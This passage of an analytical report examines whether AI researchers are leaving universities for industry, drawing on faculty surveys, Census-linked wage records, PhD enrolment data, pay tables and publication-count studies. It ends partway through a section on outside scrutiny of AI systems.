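Retirement and moves to other universities account for 77 percent of the losses. Moves to non-academic jobs, which the association treats as departures to industry, account for 7.5 percent. Even if everyone in the "other", "part time" and "unknown" rows had gone to a company, the share would be 21 percent. The departments that answered had at least 3,570 tenured and tenure-track professors, so the 20 who left for non-academic jobs were at most about one in 180.

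More people moved in the opposite direction, with departments reporting 55 hires from industry in 2025 across all kinds of faculty job. According to the association's commentary, most of them took posts off the tenure track, but its own numbers suggest otherwise. Of the 218 assistant professors with a known source, 82 came from postdocs, 74 from other universities and about 37 directly from a PhD, which leaves about 25 from industry, the only other source listed. The 2025 counts show no brain drain among computing faculty as a whole, if the term means a net loss of people from universities to companies.

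This result is stronger than the popular claim suggests, but there are several reasons to interpret it cautiously.

The survey counts faculty members, so a department that loses a well-known machine learning professor and hires a 30-year-old from a company shows no net change, even though it has lost an established lab and several students may have lost their adviser.

The survey also covers all of computing, and its figures for departures are not broken down by specialty or rank. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the professors worked on AI and that all 20 people who left for non-academic jobs came from that group. Universities would have lost nearly 3 percent of their AI professors in one year, and at that rate they would lose about 13 percent in five years. Databases and programming languages would have lost nobody to non-academic jobs. The figures are as consistent with this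 case as with departures spread evenly across specialties.

The survey's list of reasons for faculty losses has no entry for leave, so departments probably don't report a professor on leave at a company as lost. If the professor resigns at the end of a two-year leave, the loss will show up two years late. Professors who work mainly for a company but keep a part-time university post may be among the 11 who switched to part time, or may not appear at all. Someone who retires at 62 and then joins a lab counts as a retirement.

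The survey also closed in February 2026, before most of the departures that drew attention later that year.

Departments reported 295 new tenure-track and tenured hires in 2025 (246 assistant, 26 associate and 23 full professors) and 267 losses, which may include teaching staff. The number of professors should therefore have risen slightly, but the cohort shows a fall of about 160. The cohort has 89 departments, while more than 100 answered the questions on hiring and losses, but that difference alone is unlikely to turn a rise into a fall. The association also moved the survey to a new platform in 2025 and changed how departments assign people to fill it in, so some departments may have counted their staff differently. Another year of data is needed before drawing conclusions from the fall at every rank.

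### Posts that stayed empty

Departments failed to fill about a quarter of their open tenure-track positions in 2025. They filled 303 of 388 assistant professorships, 26 of 46 associate professorships and 31 of 43 full professorships. Private universities filled 70 percent of their assistant professorships, compared with 82 percent at public universities.

Departments gave 98 reasons for unfilled positions of all kinds. The most common, given 45 times, was that the candidate had turned the job down. In 21 cases the department had found nobody who met its goals, in 15 the search was still going on, and in 7 the department was leaving the post empty for administrative reasons. The rest fell under "other".

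Some of the 45 surely involved candidates who chose companies over universities, but the survey doesn't ask where the candidates went. A candidate with four university offers has to refuse three of them, and those refusals don't affect the balance between universities and companies. Since 101 professors changed universities in the same year, a good part of the refusals may be of that sort. The National Academies heard evidence on hiring from people in several sectors and concluded that the supply of PhDs was largely keeping pace with demand at leading research universities. It found a shortage in teaching-focused universities, many of which the Taulbee Survey doesn't cover, and in government and national security work.

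Departments that answered in 2025 still planned to grow, with 11.5 percent more assistant professors within a year and 18.7 percent more within two. Departments have missed such targets before. In figures published by Stanford HAI, they had 4,220 tenure-track faculty in 2024–25 and expected 4,523 a year later, a rise of 7 percent, but the steady cohort then reported a fall of nearly 5 percent.

### Fewer new doctoral students

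The number of students starting a computer-science PhD fell by 15 percent in 2025. In the steady cohort, it peaked at 1,714 in 2021, was almost as high in 2024, and then dropped to 1,446. Total enrolment and the number of doctorates awarded both reached records that year because they depend on the large classes that entered earlier.

Applications to the cohort rose from 19,913 in 2022 to 35,490 in 2025, and applications from abroad nearly doubled, so a lack of interest does not explain the drop. One person can apply to a dozen departments, so the number of applicants may have grown less, but there is little sign in these figures that students are giving up the PhD for company jobs.

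NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026) reports that the number of new full-time doctoral students in the United States also fell across science, engineering and health, by 9.9 percent in 2025. The number fell by 16.2 percent among foreign students and 4.4 percent among US citizens and permanent residents, according to 周 (2026), in *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？*, a Chinese news article on the same data. Foreign students made up about 70 percent of the new computer-science doctoral students with known residency in 2025. If each group had shrunk at its national rate, computing's intake would have fallen by about 13 percent. That would account for most of the 15 percent fall without any cause specific to AI.

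周 attributes the national fall mainly to immigration policy and to uncertainty about federal research money, which makes universities reluctant to promise five or six years of support, but says one year of data cannot settle the cause. This explanation fits the drop in new NSF grants in fiscal 2025. Because of the fall, a professor with plenty of GPUs may have nobody to use them.

The decline seems to have continued into 2026. 周 reports that doctoral admissions across all fields fell by 15 percent at 55 major research universities for autumn 2026. In *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026*, Alonso (2026) reports from preliminary data that the number of international graduate students in the United States also fell by 15 percent that autumn, though this count includes master's students.

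The median computing PhD takes seven years from the start of graduate school, including any master's study. Most 2024 graduates had therefore started well before ChatGPT, and the smaller classes that entered in 2025 and 2026 will graduate in the early 2030s. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* warns of fewer candidates for faculty posts and postdocs by then. The smaller classes will affect university labs sooner, because students do much of the research before they graduate.

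## Pay and job moves in linked employment records

Wage records can show what new PhDs earn in their first jobs and whether they later move on, which department counts do not. American employers report every worker's pay to their state each quarter for unemployment insurance, and the US Census Bureau combines the reports into one database. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked that database to academic papers and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021.

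### Who counts as an AI researcher

The papers come from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that lists each paper's subject, its authors and their institutions. Akcigit and colleagues count someone as an AI researcher if they have published most in one of seven subjects: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, pattern recognition, natural language processing, mathematical optimisation or data science. The person counts from their first paper onwards, even if they never write another.

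The link between a paper and a pay record takes three steps:

1. Search the Census Bureau's records for people with the author's name who live within 50 miles of the institution on the paper. This often produces several candidates.
2. Find the institution in the bureau's register of employers.
3. Keep the candidate who had a job with that employer within two years of the paper.

Linking authors to employment records worked for 63 percent of author-paper pairs. The method fails for people who live far from the institution they list, and it is less reliable for the 16 percent of authors whose first or last name appears only as an initial.

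"Industry" in the study means any employer that is not a college, university or business school, so it includes hospitals. The study classifies someone with two jobs by the one that pays more. A professor on leave at a company therefore counts as having left academia, as does one who works there half-time for more than the university pays. The study excludes engineers who train models but have never published.

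The data stop the year before ChatGPT came out, so the study has nothing on the hiring of the past five years.

### From 48 to 68 percent in industry

The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. By the study's count, the number in universities also grew over that period, from about 3,800 to 12,000, while the number in industry grew from 3,500 to 22,500.

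Much of that shift was not specific to AI. In Akcigit and colleagues' matching counts for scientists in all fields, industry's share rose from 43 to 58 percent, a gain of 14 points, compared with 17 points for AI researchers. If expensive computing were the main reason for the change in AI, industry's share should have risen much less in the rest of science.

The way the sample grows over time probably raises both numbers. Someone who published one paper as a student in 2008 and has written software for a bank ever since still counts as an AI researcher in industry in 2019. The sample accumulates such people over the years but lacks their equivalents from the early 1990s, because the link needs a pay record close to the date of a paper and the records start in 2001. Industry's share would then rise even if every generation of students made the same choices.

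Industry's share of AI papers, by contrast, rose only from 27 to 32 percent, so many of the people counted as working in industry evidently do not publish much.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found a large shift towards top technology firms among 150,000 computer science researchers between 2005 and 2020. They also found that publishing at AI conferences predicts a move to one of those firms better than it predicts a move to a university. Their sample is different from the Census-linked one and more than three times as large, so the general direction of movement does not depend on the Census Bureau's matching.

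### Who leaves, and for which firms

The share of university AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 percent through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Younger researchers accounted for most of the increase. In 2021, 6.6 percent of those under 40 left, against 1.1 percent of those aged 40 or over. At those rates, and ignoring anyone who returned, 29 percent of the younger researchers would leave within five years, compared with about 5 percent of the older ones.

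These younger leavers are often not professors, because the sample includes anyone with a paper and a university wage, including many PhD students and postdocs. A student who publishes, graduates and joins a company is counted as a researcher leaving academia. The rate for the over-40s is a better guide to how often established staff leave. It is about twice the one in 180 that the Taulbee departments reported for 2025, but it also includes leave and half-time arrangements that those departments may not have reported.

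Leaving was common well before large models. The under-40 rate was 3.1 percent at the start of the data and 4.4 percent in 2010. It reached about 5.2 percent by 2017, then rose more in the next four years than it had in the previous seven. Akcigit and colleagues date this faster rise to Google's 2017 publication of the transformer, the model design behind today's language models. But the technology hiring boom of those years may also have raised the last data point.

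After 2017 the additional leavers went to "incumbents", which the study defines as firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The share of under-40s moving to such firms each year rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while the share moving to all other firms stayed at 2.6 percent. The definition could explain part of why the extra leavers appear to have chosen old firms, though not why more people left overall. Google dates from 1998, so it would have become an incumbent in about 2018, and researchers joining it would have been counted as moving to an incumbent only from then on, just after the supposed turning point. Meta, which dates from 2004, was too young to count at any time in the data.

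About 70 percent of researchers who left for industry stayed there over the next five years, so up to 30 percent may have returned to universities. The leaving rate does not count these returns.

Professors also take company work without leaving their universities. The share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9 percent in 2001 to 2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017 to 2021, while the share for scientists in general barely changed. The true figures must be higher, since the state wage reports leave out consulting fees.

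### Pay at the top and in the middle

The pay figures include salary, bonuses, vested stock and exercised options, but not unexercised options or gains on shares people still hold. The table is in 2015 dollars. Each entry is the pay at the cut-off for the top 1 or top 10 percent of AI researchers in that sector.

| Cut-off | Sector | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | Industry | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
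| Top 1 percent | Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Top 10 percent | Industry | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Top 10 percent | Universities | $183,500 | $185,700 |

Among the top 1 percent of earners in AI, the pay gap between industry and universities grew from $294,000 a year in 2001 to about $1.5 million in 2021. Industry pay was twice university pay in 2001 and five times as high by 2021. The gap grew by 400 percent in AI, compared with 75 percent among scientists of all fields, so AI stands out in the growth of its pay gap, though not in its employment shares.

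The headline figure concerns only the 200 or so people, out of some 22,500 AI researchers in industry, who earned more than the top 1 percent cut-off. The top 10 percent row is a better guide to what a good but not famous researcher could expect, and its ratio rose from 1.3 to 2.8. Between 2001–2010 and 2011–2021, the average man's real pay rose from $120,000 to $158,000 in industry and fell from $99,000 to $93,000 in universities. Women earned less than men in both sectors, and in the later decade the gap was 28 percent in industry and 17 percent in universities.

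Because vested stock counts as wages, some of the rise at the top reflects share prices. Suppose a company gave a researcher $400,000 of its shares, vesting over four years, and the price then tripled. The researcher would receive $300,000 a year instead of the expected $100,000. Large technology companies' shares rose steeply in the 2010s. A professor weighing an offer in 2014 could not have known they would, so the pay gap in the later records may be wider than the gap that persuaded people to move.

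The widely repeated finding that average academic pay for AI researchers fell by 22 percent in real terms mostly reflects a change in who is in the sample. Akcigit and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing number of PhD students and adjuncts, whose recorded pay is low. Across all the scientists in their data, average academic pay fell by less than 1 percent.

### What professors earn now

The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries* gives much more recent figures for US computing departments, reporting nine-month salaries in current dollars as of July 2025. Its percentiles compare departments' average salaries at each rank, so they do not show what a single very well-paid professor earns.

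| Rank | Median | 90th percentile | Median for new hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | $131,032 | $156,271 | $128,000 |
| Associate professor | $149,014 | $183,724 | $160,100 |
| Full professor | $203,943 | $272,983 | $214,008 |
| Postdoc | $66,504 | $79,466 | $63,004 |

Private universities pay more than public ones, with a median of $230,000 for full professors compared with $201,000. Three months of summer pay, from grants or other sources, would raise the median full professor's pay to about $272,000.

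Consumer prices rose by about 35 percent between mid-2015 and mid-2025. In 2025 dollars, the pay cut-offs for the top 1 percent in 2021 were about $530,000 in universities and $2.6 million in industry. The press has since reported far higher offers to star researchers. The median full professor with a full summer's pay earns about a tenth of the industry cut-off.

The conversion also confirms that the typical academic in the Census data is not a professor. Academics in the data earned an average of $87,000 in 2021, or about $104,000 in 2025 dollars for a full year. Assistant professors earn more than that in nine months in all but the lowest-paying tenth of departments.

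Computing professors are well paid by university standards. Full-time faculty across all subjects earned an average of $105,657 in 2024–25, and their purchasing power was 5.9 percent below its pre-pandemic peak, according to the *Higher Education Faculty Salary Analysis* from the NEA, the largest American teachers' union.

A new PhD who takes an ordinary industry job may not earn more than one who becomes an assistant professor. VnExpress' *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* reports a survey of 150 employers by NACE, an American association of colleges and recruiters. The employers expected to pay new engineering PhDs $117,375 on average in 2026, and new computer science PhDs only slightly more. A new assistant professor gets $128,000 for nine months. The survey leaves out stock, and an average over 150 mixed employers is a poor guide to pay at frontier labs. But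 most new PhDs don't join a frontier lab, and for them industry can pay only a little more than a professorship, or even less, though they can't count on getting a professorship.

### What changes after a move

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved from a university to industry between 2004 and 2018 with researchers who moved from one university to another in the same period. Using people who stayed in their jobs as the comparison would have mixed the effects of leaving with the effects of being inclined to change jobs. The study compared only people of the same age and field in the same year, and followed each person for three years after the move. Those who moved to industry had all spent four years in universities and then stayed four in industry, so this group excludes people who soon went back.

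The method, called difference-in-differences, measures how much more one group changed than the other. In a made-up example, researchers who join companies go from 2 papers a year to 1, while those who change universities go from 3 to 3.5. The first group's output halves and the second's grows by a sixth, so the first group's output falls by 57 percent relative to the second's (0.5 / 1.17 − 1 = −0.57).

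The table gives each group's averages before the move and the relative change three years after it. The study reports average earnings as logarithms whose values are plausible only as quarterly pay, so the dollar amounts below are converted to annual pay.

| Outcome | Joined industry: before | Changed university: before | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a paper that year | 65% | 66% | −30 points |
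| Papers a year | 2.09 | 3.39 | −65% |
| Obtained a patent that year | 4% | 3% | +6 points |
| Patents a year | 0.06 | 0.04 | +530% |
| Annual pay, 2015 dollars | about $57,000 | about $90,000 | +63% |

The fall in papers is the most solid result. The share of people publishing in a given year dropped 30 points from 65 percent, so nearly half of those who would have published no longer did. (The study's text describes this as a one-third reduction, which does not match the 65 percent baseline.) The number of papers fell by 57 to 71 percent (95 percent range). Someone who had been writing two papers a year would write about three every four years.

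The 530 percent rise in patenting is small in absolute terms because it starts from only 0.06 patents a year. The new rate is 0.38, so a researcher goes from one patent every 17 years to one every two and a half. For each additional patent, researchers publish about four fewer papers. The patent estimate is also very imprecise because so few people had any patents to begin with. Its 95 percent range runs from about +120 to +1,700 percent, and the estimate for one year after the move is more than twice the one for year three.

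Researchers who left for industry gained 63 percent in pay relative to the comparison group, who changed universities, but they started far behind. A gain of that size takes $57,000 to about $93,000, roughly 3 percent above the comparison group's $90,000. The average researcher who left for industry in those years therefore ended up earning about the same as the average researcher who changed universities, not 63 percent more.

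A starting salary of $57,000 also suggests that most of the people leaving were postdocs, research staff or students late in a long PhD. In 2015 dollars, the current median is about $49,000 for a postdoc and about $97,000 for an assistant professor. The typical move in these records looks more like a junior academic finding a permanent job than a company recruiting a star.

### Selection

Before moving, researchers who joined industry wrote 2.09 papers a year and those who changed universities wrote 3.39, as one would expect if universities mostly hire people who publish a lot. The method allows for this gap but requires the two groups to have been on parallel trends. Akcigit and colleagues tested this and found no sign of diverging trends for AI researchers in the years before the move. They also dropped the last year before each move, when people may be busy with interviews.

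The test cannot rule out that researchers changed their career plans before they moved. A postdoc who gives up on an academic career in March and joins a company in September would have written fewer papers even if the company had encouraged publishing. In that case, some of the 65 percent reflects the decision to leave academia and the rest reflects the company's rules, but the study cannot separate the two. People who had always published for their own satisfaction may also have been the ones who stayed in universities.

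### Pay or compute?

Akcigit and colleagues describe the firms that attract researchers as "compute-rich", and the Becker Friedman Institute's summary says that the cost of hardware and data has shifted the advantage away from universities. But the linked records show what people earned, where they worked and what they published, not their access to computing. Pay at the top of industry and the computing power of the same companies both rose sharply in the 2010s, so the timing fits either as an explanation for the moves.

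Some of the results bear on whether pay or computing better explains the moves. In 2001, when a single computer was enough for most machine-learning research, young researchers were already leaving at nearly half the 2021 rate. Scientists in general also shifted towards industry over the two decades, and those who left gained 23 percent in pay relative to their peers. A lack of GPUs can hardly explain why most of them moved. Computing could still explain the additional departures among AI researchers after 2010, but pay rose so steeply in their case that it could account for all of them.

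Pay doesn't necessarily explain the moves either. Most of those who left ended up earning only as much as academics who had found a better university job. Job security, the visa rules discussed earlier or access to computing may have mattered as much to them. For the few at the top, the difference in pay is large enough to explain the move by itself, although other reasons may also have played a part.

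An analyst could use the same records to test, as suggested earlier, whether people who need the most compute leave at higher rates. Much work in mathematical optimisation needs only pencil and paper, so the analyst could compare optimisation researchers with computer vision researchers who got similar raises. But Akcigit and colleagues report results only for the seven subjects combined.

### AI-written dissertations and first jobs

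Another new dataset links doctoral dissertations to graduates' first jobs. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) collected the dissertations of about 226,000 people who earned US doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) between 2019 and May 2026. They ran each abstract through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text, and checked on a random sample of full dissertations that the abstract is a fair guide to the rest. They then found graduates' first jobs on LinkedIn.

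The share of dissertation abstracts containing AI writing rose from zero before 2023 to 29 percent in the first five months of 2026. In mathematics and computer science it was 36 percent, the highest of any field, according to 科学网's *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (2026), a Chinese account of Nature's report on the study. Fewer than 5 percent of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI.

Among people from the same programme and year, those with AI writing in their dissertations were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. 科学网 reports that, among graduates who had also taken their first degree in the United States, those with AI writing were 17 percent less likely to enter academia and 16 percent more likely to enter industry. The association was weaker for those who had studied abroad. In the abstract of the paper's first version, released on 5 October,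 Gross and colleagues wrote that users were more likely to enter "non-tenure-track roles or industry". In the 20 October version, they mention only industry.

Gross suggested to Nature that relying on AI may weaken the writing and critical thinking that students develop by working out their own arguments. But he also said that students who already plan to work in a company have less to lose by letting AI write their thesis, since no one will judge them on it. Their career choice would then explain their AI use, which is the simplest reason to doubt that AI pushed anyone out of academia.

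Other causes could produce the same pattern. A student with a job offer and a start date has to finish quickly, and may use AI to do so. Comparing people in the same programme does not hold their research subject constant. Within one computing department, a student of language models is more likely than a student of logic both to write with them and to get an offer from an AI company. Students who struggle with research may turn to AI and also fail to get a postdoc. Weinberg (2026), in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations*, notes that a detection score does not show how a student used the tool. Someone who had it polish an abstract may get a similar score to someone who had it write the whole thesis, which makes any link to skill harder to detect. Gross and colleagues accept that they cannot say why users are less likely to enter academia, or whether writing with AI harmed anyone's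 research ability.

Even if the whole association were causal, it would explain little of the movement out of universities. If 35 percent of a year's computing PhDs would go into academia without AI, the 17 percent reduction among the 36 percent who use it would lower the academic share to about 33 percent. That two-point drop is much smaller than the seven-point drop in the Taulbee figures between 2024 and 2025.

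## Publication records: who does which research

Wage records show where researchers work and what they earn, but not what they study. To learn that, analysts count papers. Nearly every paper lists its authors' employers, so a large enough collection shows how much research comes from companies and on which topics, though the results depend heavily on the counting method.

### How to count a company paper

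Researchers usually count a paper as industrial if at least one author works for a company. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) applies this rule to about 58,700 papers on natural language processing and finds that 27.7 percent are industrial. Only 2.7 percent of all the papers had company authors alone, so about nine in ten industrial papers also had an author from outside industry.

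The measured share of company research depends just as much on which papers are counted. Companies concentrate on a few prestigious conferences, and more than a third of papers at EMNLP, a leading conference for language processing, have a company author. The share is much smaller in wider collections. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites an earlier study by Färber and Tampakis that counted 72,000 purely academic AI papers, 3,800 joint ones and 1,500 from companies alone, so about 7 percent had a company author. Poleg's *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors* also finds company authors on only a small minority of indexed AI articles up to 2025.

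Researchers with two employers also make papers harder to count. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, give the example of Yann LeCun, who worked for both New York University and Facebook. If he writes a paper with someone at Google, the usual rule credits the university with one paper and the companies with one. Ahmed and Wahed also tried a weighted count that gives each of the two authors half a paper and splits LeCun's half between his employers, so the university gets a quarter of the paper and the companies three-quarters.

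Student interns similarly inflate the company figures, because a PhD student who spends a summer at a company often lists it as an affiliation on the resulting paper. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, deal with this by giving each person one employer per year, the one on most of that year's papers. That removes many interns but also hides the second job of a professor who works half-time at a company.

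Publication records miss work that companies don't publish, however the papers are counted. A researcher who leaves a university for a company and stops publishing looks the same in these records as an academic who has stopped publishing. Jurowetzki and colleagues followed 60,701 AI researchers worldwide who had been visible in the records for at least five years, and 89 percent of them never had a company as their main employer. In the American wage records described earlier, 68 percent of AI researchers worked in industry in 2019. The two studies differ in the countries they cover and in their definitions, but people who joined companies and stopped publishing probably account for much of the gap.

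### Who gained and who lost after 2012

Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at 57 leading computer science conferences, ten of them in AI. They treated AlexNet's victory in 2012 as a surprise that suddenly made GPUs valuable for AI but changed little in fields such as software engineering.

To estimate what would have happened without the surprise, they used generalised synthetic control. This method builds a statistical stand-in for each AI conference from the 47 conferences outside AI, choosing the mixture that best matches the AI conference's record before 2012. The effect is the difference between the real conference and its stand-in after 2012. The table gives this difference in papers per conference per year, with universities grouped by QS world ranking.

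| Group | Usual count | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | +46.6 | +26.0 |
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

In the usual count, the figures for universities ranked 51 to 200 are indistinguishable from zero. The weighted count roughly halves the gains of companies and elite universities, because so many of their extra papers were joint. Companies published 41 more papers per conference with universities than the stand-in predicted, and 8 more on their own. Of these joint papers, 26 were with the top 50 universities and 4 with those ranked 301 to 500.

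The general pattern holds up fairly well. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they moved the date of the surprise to 2009, or when they treated software engineering conferences as AI conferences. Switching to the US News ranking cuts the elite universities' gain to 19 papers, but universities ranked 201 to 300 still lose about 15.

The estimates in the table hold the size of each conference constant, so a minus sign does not mean that a university published less than it used to. The AI conferences grew enormously, and a university ranked 250th could have doubled its output and still have fallen short of its stand-in. Ahmed and Wahed write that companies and elite universities "crowded out" the others, but when conference size is fixed, any gain for one group must appear as a loss for another.

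The evidence that compute caused the split is weaker. Ahmed and Wahed compared their results with OpenAI's estimates of the compute used by the best-known models each year, and companies gained most as compute rose. But company pay, the size of private datasets and many other things also rose steadily after 2012, and any of them would have matched too. The technology companies' gain stayed small until about 2014 and grew sharply from 2016, when experiments on many GPUs became common. That timing fits the compute explanation better than a 2012 start would, since AlexNet needed only two GPUs.

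Ahmed and Wahed also concede that they may overstate the companies' later gains. If companies moved researchers into AI from other branches of computer science, they would have published less at the conferences used for comparison.

They continued the work with Neil Thompson of MIT in a 2023 article in *Science*. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduced the article with the claim that industry increasingly dominates computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. At leading AI conferences, the share of papers with a company co-author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. The three also tracked who held the best score on 20 benchmarks. Companies, alone or with universities, held it 62 percent of the time before 2017 and 91 percent of the time from 2020 on.

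Scale helps more in setting a benchmark record than in producing an ordinary paper, so the companies' larger lead in records is unsurprising. According to the article, records still matter because the models that set them also shape basic research. Google researchers invented the transformer, and it went into products almost immediately.

### Compute-heavy topics and company-made models

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, counted words such as "GPU", "large-scale" and "billion" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. Where such words became 10 percent more common, the share of papers written by academics alone fell by 1.73 percent. In language modelling, it fell by 2.76 percent.

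The direction is clear but the effect is small. Over the decade, compute words became 33 percent more common in company abstracts and 18 percent more common in academic ones. Each 10 percent rise in compute words goes with a 1.73 percent fall in the academic-only share, so even the larger rise goes with a fall of less than 6 percent. The word list also includes "size", "days" and "costs", which appear in many papers that have nothing to do with large computers. Besiroglu and colleagues report that sensible changes to the list do not alter the overall pattern.

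In papers from NeurIPS 2021, one of the field's main conferences, teams with a company author reported hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams did. About 30 percent of the company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team. Academics and company researchers reported similar GPU-hours in the surveys described earlier, but this gap in hardware supports the suspicion that the academics' hours were on slower chips.

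Besiroglu and colleagues also describe academics turning to open models built by companies. Their main example is BERT, a language model that Google released with its weights in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3 percent of the conference's papers. So many people studied how the model works that the research got its own name, "BERTology". The count includes papers from companies, so it shows that BERT was popular but only suggests that universities changed direction.

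### Which academics move

Jurowetzki and colleagues used publication records to study which academics move to companies. Starting from 786,118 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020, they built each author's job history from the listed affiliations. They then estimated how a researcher's characteristics change the chance that their main employer becomes a company in any given year.

Jurowetzki and colleagues came close to testing whether people who need more computing leave at higher rates, as proposed at the start of this report. An academic who published on deep learning in a given year was about 76 percent more likely to move to industry than one who did not. But deep-learning papers attracted many citations in those years, and companies like to hire highly cited people. Once the researchers allowed for citations, output and co-authors, the difference shrank to 19 percent. Doubling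 a researcher's total citations went with a larger increase, 31 percent, while publishing more papers went with a slightly lower chance of moving.

The true figure for deep learning probably lies between 19 and 76 percent, since working on a fashionable, compute-heavy topic is one way to get cited. Even the true figure would not show whether researchers want more money or more computing power, which Jurowetzki and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell without salary data.

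Moves to industry were concentrated at the top-ranked universities. A quarter of job changes from the five universities ranked highest by the Nature Index were to companies, most often to Google. Fewer researchers moved from companies back to universities.

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by the same group, used a different database and again found that young, highly cited people at leading institutions were the most likely to leave. According to Schneier on Security, the paper's model estimates that a highly cited researcher five years into a career is 100 times as likely to move the following year as a ten-year veteran with average citations. Because the two differ in both career length and citations, the ratio is little evidence of the effect of either one alone.

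Citations and acceptances could just identify able people whom companies would have hired anyway. To separate the effect of acceptance from ability, Miserocchi and colleagues compared authors accepted at a leading AI conference with similar authors whom it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The effect was stronger for men, while women who were students or postdocs became more likely to get a tenure-track job. Companies therefore choose whom to hire partly by who is accepted at the conferences that academics value most.

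Studies disagree about what happens to researchers' work after they move to industry. In 2021, Jurowetzki and colleagues matched each researcher who left with a similar one who stayed. They found that movers rose about 8 points in the citation ranking (where 100 is the top), then lost 0.7 of a point a year, so the advantage would take over a decade to disappear. The 2025 paper reports lower novelty and impact after the move. Both results cover only researchers who kept publishing, and the wage records showed that movers' output drops steeply.

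### Company publishing since 2020

The share of AI papers with company authors has fallen since about 2020. Much of the alarm about companies taking over AI research rests on data that end around then. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences, covering 2014 to 2024. They classified a paper as industrial if any author worked for a company. The industrial share peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell, but it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that the share of papers written jointly by industry and academia was flat from 2010 to 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021 and then declined.

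Company funding of university research must also be counted separately, because professors who receive it still list their university affiliation. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) puts the share of papers with industry funding at 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022. The drop is too small, and the period too short, to establish a trend.

Secrecy is one possible explanation for the lower company share. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products, and that what they still submit may be essentially academic research by people with academic habits. Frontier labs do keep some methods secret, including the algorithms behind recent Claude models.

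But a falling share can also mean that universities' output grew faster. The five conferences accepted 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so company output could have risen every year while its share fell. Much of the growth has come from Asia. Nine of the ten most productive academic institutions in the 2025 study of joint papers are there, and the other is Carnegie Mellon. Outsiders cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of growth because they have no record of what companies decided not to publish.

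Counts for individual companies are even less reliable. The 2025 study uses software to extract affiliations from the papers' PDF files and lists 612 papers for Microsoft Research Asia and 57 for Google. Jurowetzki and colleagues credit Google with 167 papers at NeurIPS 2019 alone, even after dividing joint papers among their authors. Google's publishing cannot explain a gap that large, so the two studies must cover different conferences or kinds of paper, or the software must have missed Google's name.

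Companies have a reason to let researchers publish, because researchers value it. Schneier on Security cites evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20 percent lower than similar jobs that forbid it. For a long time, this made openness a cheap way to recruit. The incentive is weaker at today's pay levels, because a company that already offers several times a professor's salary can pay the difference and keep its methods secret.

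Studies differ on whether company papers are less open than university ones. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models and found that 81 percent of all-academic teams released their code, compared with about 49 percent of all-company teams. Coakley and colleagues compared academic and industrial papers on seven kinds of documentation, including code, data and hardware, for each conference and year they studied. Academic papers were better documented in 177 comparisons and industrial papers in 200, a difference that chance could explain. Industrial papers were behind until 2018 and usually ahead afterwards.

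Different definitions explain some of the disagreement. Coakley and colleagues count a paper by four academics and one Google employee as industrial, while Besiroglu and colleagues count it as only one-fifth industrial. The Besiroglu estimate is in effect for papers written by companies alone, which have no university co-author to insist on releasing the code. That estimate is rough, though, because it is based on only 94 papers.

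Universities and companies also write together less than the growth of joint papers suggests. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) examined AI preprints, papers that authors post online before review, from 2021 to 2025. Mixed papers, with both university and company authors, were between 23 and 37 percent as common as they would be if authors chose their colleagues at random. People mostly write with nearby colleagues, so a low ratio is expected. It is more informative that the ratio did not rise as the number of papers quadrupled. Many preprints lack clear affiliations, and some of those turned out to be mixed.

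### Outside scrutiny or a division of labour

Besiroglu and colleagues worry most that AI systems will get too little scrutiny. Customers, and often regulators, cannot easily judge the risks of these systems, so an AI company has less reason to look hard for faults than, say, a carmaker does. It may also prefer not to publish the faults it finds. Professors, particularly those with tenure, can publish unwelcome results without risking their jobs.

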